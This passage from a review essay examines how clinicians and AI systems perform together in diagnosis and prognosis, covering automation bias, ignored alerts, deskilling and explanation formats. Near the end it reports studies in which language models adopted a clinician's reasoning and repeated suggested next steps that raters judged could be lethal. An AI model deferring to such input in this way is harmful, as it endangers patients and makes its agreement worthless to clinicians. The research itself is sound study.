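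1. Language models already match or outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who depend on it may lose their skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
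4. Doctors are therefore likely to make the AI's results worse when they step in to correct its errors.

They conclude that AI alone will probably provide better care in these five tasks than doctors would, with or without AI. They also conclude that it could be ready for some, "maybe many", workflows by 2030. Prognosis is not one of the five tasks.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine doctors on 302 of them. It also cites a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

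Most of the evidence comes from simulated or written cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, although the insulin trial involved real patients. In another study they cite, the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. However, the models in these studies are now well behind the best available, so the first step is probably safer for written cases than the studies suggest.

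Better performance on a task may not make patients healthier. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that the five tasks are an incomplete measure of care, though not what AI alone would achieve, because the AI was advising clinicians. In an interview with Narang (2026), Adam Rodman makes a similar point about a study of diagnosis in an emergency room. He says the model's accuracy held up with real clinical data, but that this doesn't mean deploying it makes a difference to patients.

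For the fourth step, Emanuel and colleagues cite algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. They also compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. The comparison has a weakness, since a medical system, unlike a chess program, can lack relevant information because it has only what someone has recorded or told it.

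Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, rejected the conclusion in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". He cites human connection and responsible stewardship, which are reasons to keep doctors involved but not evidence against the findings on accuracy. The law may also require a doctor's review, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

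### The 106 experiments

The third step rests largely on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. To compare results across experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations, a unit in which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

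People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The second difference depended heavily on which was better. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

Two of the experiments show the pattern clearly because the AI was right 73% of the time in both. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In the 100-patient example, greater skill at the task would increase a and reduce b.

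These results support the third step as a description of what usually happened, but they don't show that it always holds. The experiments varied widely, and in more than 95% of the combinations a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and they showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. The comparison with "the better of the two" also depends on knowing which is more accurate, and a hospital may not know that for its own patients when it has to choose.

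The age of the evidence matters too. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. The 106 experiments are older still. Relying on them while dismissing the meta-analysis isn't quite a double standard, since how people respond to a better adviser may change more slowly than the advisers do. But how doctors respond to systems that can discuss a case with them remains an open question.

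*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same experiments and offers a different explanation for the poor results. Typical participants had one session of about 30 cases and never learned which answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12, while without feedback they fell short by 0.17. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and no experiment varied the feedback, so the explanation is promising but does not refute the earlier analysis.

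Learning from feedback is likely to be harder for prognosis than for most tasks. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A doctor who overrides a 30-day estimate waits a month for the outcome. By then the patient may have left the ward, and the doctor's own decisions may have contributed to the outcome.

### Later studies with clinicians

Most studies find that AI helps clinicians, but it is less clear whether clinicians working with AI do better than AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI, usually measured over the short term on a diagnostic task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely achieves full complementarity.

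Emanuel and colleagues cite a study of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, according to epocrates, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This result fits their argument best, because the doctors scored well below the system they could consult.

But a different way of working can close most of that gap. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) randomised 70 clinicians in another test of diagnosis. The clinician and a custom version of GPT each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the combination. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*,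 doctors with AI also performed about as well as the AI alone, though the results were too uncertain to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

Neither study found the large loss that the third step would predict, and neither showed that the clinicians improved on the AI. In a trial where the AI alone scores 90%, the doctor's review needs a justification other than the average score, such as catching rare dangerous errors or supplying information missing from the written case.

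### Facts and wishes outside the record

Written cases give the doctor and the AI the same information, but at the bedside the doctor may know more. She may have seen that a patient can't get out of bed, or heard from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets a month ago. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows why such facts make it hard to divide the work between doctor and AI. A program that assigns each case to one or the other has to predict which will do better. If the doctor's advantage comes from facts the program can't observe, it can't reliably identify the cases that should go to her.

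This is a real but limited objection to removing the doctor from prognosis. Extra information helps only if she weighs it well. The clinicians at City of Hope knew things about their patients that were not in the model's data, yet their predictions of death were right much less often than the model's. Some missing facts can also be added to the record, and a system that talks to patients can ask for them. Emanuel and colleagues think AI already does some tasks well, including gathering information.

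The patient's wishes can change the prognosis. If the man would refuse a ventilator, an estimate based on patients who mostly accepted one may underestimate his risk. His wishes also determine what the prognosis is used for. With the same 30% risk, one patient may want intensive care and another may want to go home, and a more accurate estimate can't show which of them is right. An autonomous system could ask about wishes too, but the experiments on accuracy did not test whether patients would tell it the truth, or whether it would recognize when a man who says he wants "everything done" means that he is afraid of being abandoned.

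A hospital could test the argument as it applies to the estimate alone. The doctor would record her probability before seeing the system's, then record a revised one and any fact she thinks the system lacked. Once the outcomes were known, the hospital could compare the accuracy of her first estimates, her revised ones and the system's for the same patients. If her revised estimates were more accurate than the system's only when she had named a missing fact, she would know to override the system only in those cases.

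## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

A doctor can discover that a system's predictions are wrong if she sees enough of the outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments to test whether doctors do this. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw only the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

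The labels did not predict who would benefit from the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it, whatever their label. The labels still influenced the 105 doctors, who gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (the difference between 70% and 20%), but the average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

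The doctors' own treatment decisions made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. To find the error, a doctor had to look at treated patients alone, who recovered equally often in both groups.

In the second experiment the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was 0 for both. The ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70 in both experiments, so some doctors may have rated how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug helped. That could explain why the ratings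 were too high, but not why they differed between the labels.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that one contributor was automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence against it. Confirmation bias may also have contributed, because the doctors used the drug mainly where they expected it to work. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

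The doctors had some excuse for trusting the labels. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates can differ by 20 percentage points through chance alone, so one doctor's results were still consistent with a modest real difference. The instructions also didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues think most participants probably assumed that someone had. Neither point justifies such a high rating for a useless drug. Doctors on a ward have far more information about their patients than a label provides, so the effect may be much larger or smaller there.

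The experiments also can't show that AI was the cause, because no group saw the same labels from another source. In an earlier study by the same researchers, internet users responded similarly when the instructions did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI.

### Wrong advice from an AI or a colleague

Doctors with training in AI can also be misled. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written diagnostic cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared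 with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice.

Only three cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 23 points. Part of that gap arose because correct advice helped the other group. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the wrong advice was than no advice. It also had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

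Zwaan and colleagues replied that wrong information from a human colleague also misleads doctors. To test whether AI misleads them more, a trial would need a control group that received the same planted errors from a colleague. If that group did just as badly, the cause would be a general tendency to follow advice. Another group that received no advice would show how much harm the errors did.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment on diagnosis, included the first of these comparisons. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine saw eight chest X-rays, each with advice written by human experts, which was wrong in two cases. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. The radiologists rated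 the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, but their accuracy did not depend on the label.

Individual doctors varied widely. Each doctor saw two cases in which the advice was wrong. Of the radiologists, 28% got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. For the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%. Two cases per doctor are too few to tell which doctors would be easily misled in general.

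Gaube and colleagues therefore support the reply by Zwaan and colleagues, at least for short written advice. A chatbot that explains its reasoning at length could be more or less persuasive than a colleague. Even if a faulty AI system and a mistaken colleague mislead doctors equally, the AI system can do more damage because it may repeat the same error on every ward that uses it.

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in medicine is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

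A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to warn them. Sánchez reports on a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. The equivalent in prognosis would be a nurse worrying less about a deteriorating patient because his name isn't on the morning list.

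### How planted errors affect the results

Researchers plant errors because real ones may be too rare to study in a few dozen cases. The advice was wrong in 25% of cases in the X-ray experiment, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% for the misled group in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. These high rates make over-reliance look more common, relative to under-reliance, than it would be with a good system.

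Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) ran a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, in which 59 nurses and nine doctors each reviewed 21 written cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

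The clinicians could partly tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They made the right choice 66% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time. They trusted wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them.

The table applies the same two rates to 1,000 recommendations, first at the experiment's accuracy and then at 90% accuracy.

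| Accuracy of the system | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, as in the experiment | 262 | 78 |
| 90% | 50 | 148 |

Over-reliance causes more than three times as many errors as under-reliance with the less accurate system, but under-reliance causes about three times as many errors as over-reliance with the more accurate one. A hospital that uses the more accurate system but reads only the 50% figure might train its staff to be more sceptical, and so increase the errors from under-reliance, which is already the larger problem.

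The rates would probably change as well, because clinicians who use a system that is nearly always right have good reason to check it less. They might accept more than half of its rare errors. Studies that plant errors therefore overstate how many patients wrong advice would affect, but may understate how often clinicians follow it when it occurs. Written cases add more uncertainty, because participants may be careless when no patient can be harmed, and they can't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

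The age of the models matters less in these experiments than in tests of accuracy, because the researchers chose which advice was wrong. Newer models should make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot if better models also give more convincing reasons for them.

### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice when reading real medical images. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes a test of AI-assisted diagnosis in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Of the decisions they changed after seeing the AI's output, 9% went from right to wrong even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners were more likely to make such changes, perhaps because they preferred their own judgement.

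The clearest sign that ward staff may rely too little on AI is the large number of alerts they ignore. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of another sepsis warning system, in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians assessed 362 alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other clinicians said that an alert had changed what they did for the patient.

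These figures don't show how much good advice the staff rejected. In the Michigan study of the first Epic model, 88% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, so dismissing most of its alerts would have been correct. Some staff may also have already treated the patient or been too busy to click on the alert. But people who dismiss alerts all day may stop looking closely enough to notice the right ones. To measure under-reliance, a hospital would have to count the dismissed alerts that were right and came early enough to help.

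Clinicians may also lose trust in a system after seeing it fail. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites two studies in which trust fell sharply after errors, even though the system was performing within its expected range. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one error in its first ten cases. A doctor who gave up on any system after one visible error would soon abandon most useful ones.

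This problem is worse for prognosis, because a correct probability can look like an error. Most patients with a 30% risk of death survive, and a doctor who counts each survivor as a false alarm will conclude that the model is usually wrong. She may remember the survivors especially well if she had painful conversations with their families about dying.

Trust also seems to fall as patients get sicker. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments at one American health system. For stable ward patients, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations. That share fell to 47% for deteriorating patients and 44% for critically ill ones, while strong distrust rose from 2% to 7% and then 12%.

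The survey asked about hypothetical situations, and 61% of the respondents had never used AI in their clinical work, so their answers may not predict what they would do. Trusting AI less for sicker patients may be reasonable, because errors do more harm when a patient is critically ill and some models rank very sick patients less accurately, as Epic's End-of-Life Care Index does in metastatic cancer. This lower trust would be under-reliance only if the system were as dependable for these patients as for others, or if it were still more accurate than the clinicians.

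### What doctors did with 1,830 mortality alerts

*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one American health system to study how doctors responded to real prognoses. A machine-learning model identified inpatients at high risk of death and sent alerts to hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care), prompting them to discuss goals of care. The doctors could also say whether they agreed with the alert. Between December 2020 and December 2024, they answered 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them.

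Doctors disagreed with the model more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill, or had certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. They may have had good reasons. For example, a model that had learned from few COVID-19 patients could easily have misjudged their risk. But the doctors' disagreement was not a reliable sign that the model was wrong.

Saleska and colleagues compared two ways of narrowing the high-risk group. One kept only the patients whose doctors agreed with the alert, and the other raised the model's threshold from 25% to 50%. Both had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57 for death within 30 days, barely better than guessing. For a yes-or-no answer, that means doctors agreed with alerts about patients who died only 10 to 14 percentage points more often than with alerts about survivors. The doctors' agreement identified more of the patients who died, but it was less accurate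 overall because it also included more survivors.

The doctors may have had prognostic skill that this study didn't detect. All these patients already had high scores, and ranking patients with similar risks is hard, as the equally poor result for the higher threshold shows. The doctors also gave only a yes or no, and they agreed with five alerts in six, so their answers could do little to separate the patients. The study still suggests that letting doctors veto a mortality alert won't do much to correct the model's errors.

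The doctors' answers were much more closely linked to what happened next. When doctors agreed with the alert, they were substantially more likely to document a goals-of-care discussion, refer the patient to palliative care or change the patient's code status (the instruction on whether to attempt resuscitation). These actions complicate comparing accuracy, because patients who have declined resuscitation are more likely to die if their heart stops. Some agreement may have helped make the prediction come true.

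Agreement may not have caused the extra action. A doctor already planning to talk to the family would probably both agree with the alert and have the conversation. Still, some evidence suggests that such notifications matter. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (2023), a study of 537 patients, Chi, Kim and colleagues found that documented goals-of-care discussions were about five times as likely for patients whose doctors received a mortality model's notification as for matched controls. The study was not randomised, and it doesn't show whether the notification changed anyone's mind about the prognosis.

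Interviews with 25 hospitalists at another American centre suggest why agreement matters so much. *From Algorithm to Action*, by Johnson, Cottingham and colleagues, reports that the doctors trusted a mortality score more when it matched their own assessment. This limits what the score can add, because a doctor who acts only on scores she agrees with may act sooner or more confidently, but will still miss the patients whose danger she has underestimated.

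### Experience and attitudes to AI

Experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less, but they don't always use it better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. In four of the five studies that compared attitudes, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. In five of the ten that compared behaviour, experts followed its advice less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear difference.

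Following less advice helps only if the advice clinicians reject is mostly wrong. Two studies in the review found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists were better than other doctors at recognising poor advice. But the experienced examiners in the Barrett's study were also more likely to reject correct advice. Expertise seems to help clinicians spot errors but also make them more reluctant to change their minds.

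AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. These mixed results may arise because less experienced clinicians have more to gain from good advice but, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, are also more prone to accept bad advice uncritically. A junior doctor on a night shift could therefore benefit most from a prognostic system and also be the most easily misled by it.

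Clinicians' prior attitudes may affect how often they follow a system's advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians with negative views of AI agreed with its recommendations less often, and one in which clinicians with more trust in technology agreed more often. Another study found no effect, and Vinas and colleagues found that doctors' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference to whom they treated. None of the reviewed studies tested whether attitudes affected performance, so a hospital can't assume that enthusiastic staff will make better decisions than sceptical ones.

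Few of these results come from studies of prognosis or from ordinary practice. Of the 45 studies, 36 concerned diagnosis and only three triage or risk assessment. Two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a system for long enough may become worse at the task without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

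That is a loss of about one detection in five, in real patients. But the study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. If the doctors used AI for certain kinds of patients once they had it, those left for ordinary colonoscopy could have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline continues or doctors recover their skill once they work without AI again.

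Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that researchers have hardly studied it over time. Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI will pull further ahead partly because doctors lose their skills. This mechanism is plausible, but very little data supports it.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from estimating a patient's chance of survival. Doctors get little feedback on their prognoses and are often inaccurate, so they may have less skill to lose. A more specific risk is that doctors who always see the score first will stop forming their own estimates. They would then come to make the same errors as the system, so their agreement with it would be weaker evidence that the score is right. Hospitals could check for this by tracking the accuracy of doctors' unaided estimates over several years.

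## What helps clinicians weigh the advice

To do better than a prognostic system alone, a clinician needs help telling good advice from bad, such as the reasons behind the advice, a rating of its reliability, or her own estimate made before seeing it. Researchers have tested all three, but mostly on diagnosis.

### Explanations

An explanation can expose an error by showing the doctor something she knows is wrong. For example, the 74-year-old man's estimated risk falls to 15% if the software assumes that his overdue lactate result is normal. If the screen lists the lactate as "normal (assumed)", a doctor still waiting for the result can see why she shouldn't rely on the 15%. But a plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, because it may give her reasons she hadn't thought of for agreeing with it.

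In 2023, regulators hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch AI errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. They saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

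Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), and even at the top of that interval, the heat maps would have offset only part of the 11.3-point drop.

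One biased model described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, but to spot the error, a clinician had to realise that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age. Many had no reason to suspect this, since two thirds of them didn't know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports. Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The surgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps.

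Language models can give their reasons in words, which are easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

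| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

*When the explanation was wrong too.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice much less often than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, perhaps because the list made them feel that they had already considered every possibility. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice just as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice errors, but it doesn't seem to have helped more than giving no explanation.

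Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. But when the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94% with the steps and 96% with the list. With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each AI group and few wrong diagnoses, the study can't show which format is best.

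Spitzer and colleagues also point out that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. This is less of a problem for a prognostic model that adds up weighted items, because the software can list exactly what each item contributed. Such a list could help a doctor avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by showing that low albumin is already one of the main contributors to the man's 30%. But the list doesn't show what would happen if she treated the low albumin.

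### Confidence ratings

A 30% risk already expresses uncertainty about whether the patient will die. A confidence rating would show how well supported the 30% is, so the doctor could give the estimate more weight for some patients than for others.

The most encouraging test of such a rating comes from diagnosis. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a percentage rating with a red, orange or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

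According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the lights were based on how confident Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 (the model that gave the advice) each were in the recommendation. The software averaged their ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

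The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects, but any improvement in telling good advice from bad more likely came from the lights. The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help a doctor pick out the wrong recommendations. It probably also overstated the accuracy of the advice in this trial, since half of the recommendations were wrong.

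But the lights can also be wrong, and a wrong light could do more harm than no light. Suppose doctors without the lights accept 50 of every 100 wrong recommendations. With the lights, they accept 25% of the wrong recommendations marked red and 70% of the others, because the absence of a red light reassures them. If the lights mark 80 of the 100 red, doctors accept 34. If the lights mark only 20 red, doctors accept 61, more than they would without the lights. In this example, the lights have to mark at least 45 of every 100 wrong recommendations red to reduce the number doctors accept.

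Planted errors may be easier for a model to catch than real ones, because the model might never have made them itself. When a model rates its own wrong answer, it may assign as much confidence to the rating as it did to the answer, and other models may make the same mistake.

There is evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. In a smaller check, Claude models often chose the same wrong answers as GPT models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same developer or if both were more accurate. Current models would get more of these questions right,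 but their remaining errors may still overlap.

A model can also keep stating high confidence when it lacks information. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on clinical questions with increasing uncertainty. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time and its stated confidence was slightly lower, so it erred on the side of caution. A Mistral model was right about half the time, but its confidence was close to 100%. Hardly any model became less confident as the uncertainty grew.

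Even experts have trouble when an AI reports low uncertainty about a wrong answer. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts judged an AI's classifications of blood cells alongside its uncertainty scores. The scores alone did not prevent overconfidence. When the experts also saw the reasons for the uncertainty, they became more confident in correct classifications and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong classifications with low uncertainty. Some experts became more confident because the reasons matched their own doubts about the image.

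Other displays changed people's behaviour without clearly improving their decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 lay people difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Highlighting uncertain words made participants agree with the model more often, while showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them check other sources less. Neither reliably made them more accurate. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors who saw maps of the AI's uncertainty trusted its work more and reviewed each scan about seven seconds faster, which is an improvement only if the AI was accurate enough to justify the extra trust.

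Better calibration of the model may not change decisions much. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed lay people forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. Calibrating the forecasts didn't bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts, but then distorting the calibrated figures did. The distortion offset the usual misreading of probabilities, in which people treat a 90% chance as if it were lower. A hospital should not distort a prognosis this way, because the doctor may repeat the figure to the family or use it in a calculation, and both require the undistorted figure.

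### Judging first or seeing the advice first

A doctor who makes her own estimate before seeing the system's can't anchor on the system's estimate, and she will see any disagreement between the two. Seeing the advice first is quicker and may suggest possibilities she would have missed. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors considerably before they had formed a hypothesis but hardly at all afterwards.

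The trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who judged the case first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored three percentage points higher overall, but this could be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. They scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient. Doctors who judged first still benefited from consulting the AI afterwards, as their scores on these parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

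However, the doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The system had instructions to make its own assessment, but the doctors' answers influenced it anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first and 3% of the time when the AI had. The trial therefore didn't test the arrangement that seems best in theory, in which the doctor and the AI answer independently.

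*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 published cases. Each model answered from the case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's reasoning. The share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Good reasoning made the models much more likely to include the correct diagnosis, partly because they could copy it from the clinician. When the reasoning omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

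The models also repeated suggested next steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them and a version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Newer models that reason at length before answering were generally harder to mislead, though not in every model family. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning in the three models tested.

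This influence makes a model's agreement less informative. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the clinician and the system agreed on 70 and were right about 60 of them, or 86%. Suppose the system is given her answer first and switches to it in half of their 30 disagreements. They now agree on 85 patients but are right about only 65 of them, or 76%. She has also lost half of the 20 warnings that would have corrected her mistakes, though all she sees is that the system agrees with her more often.

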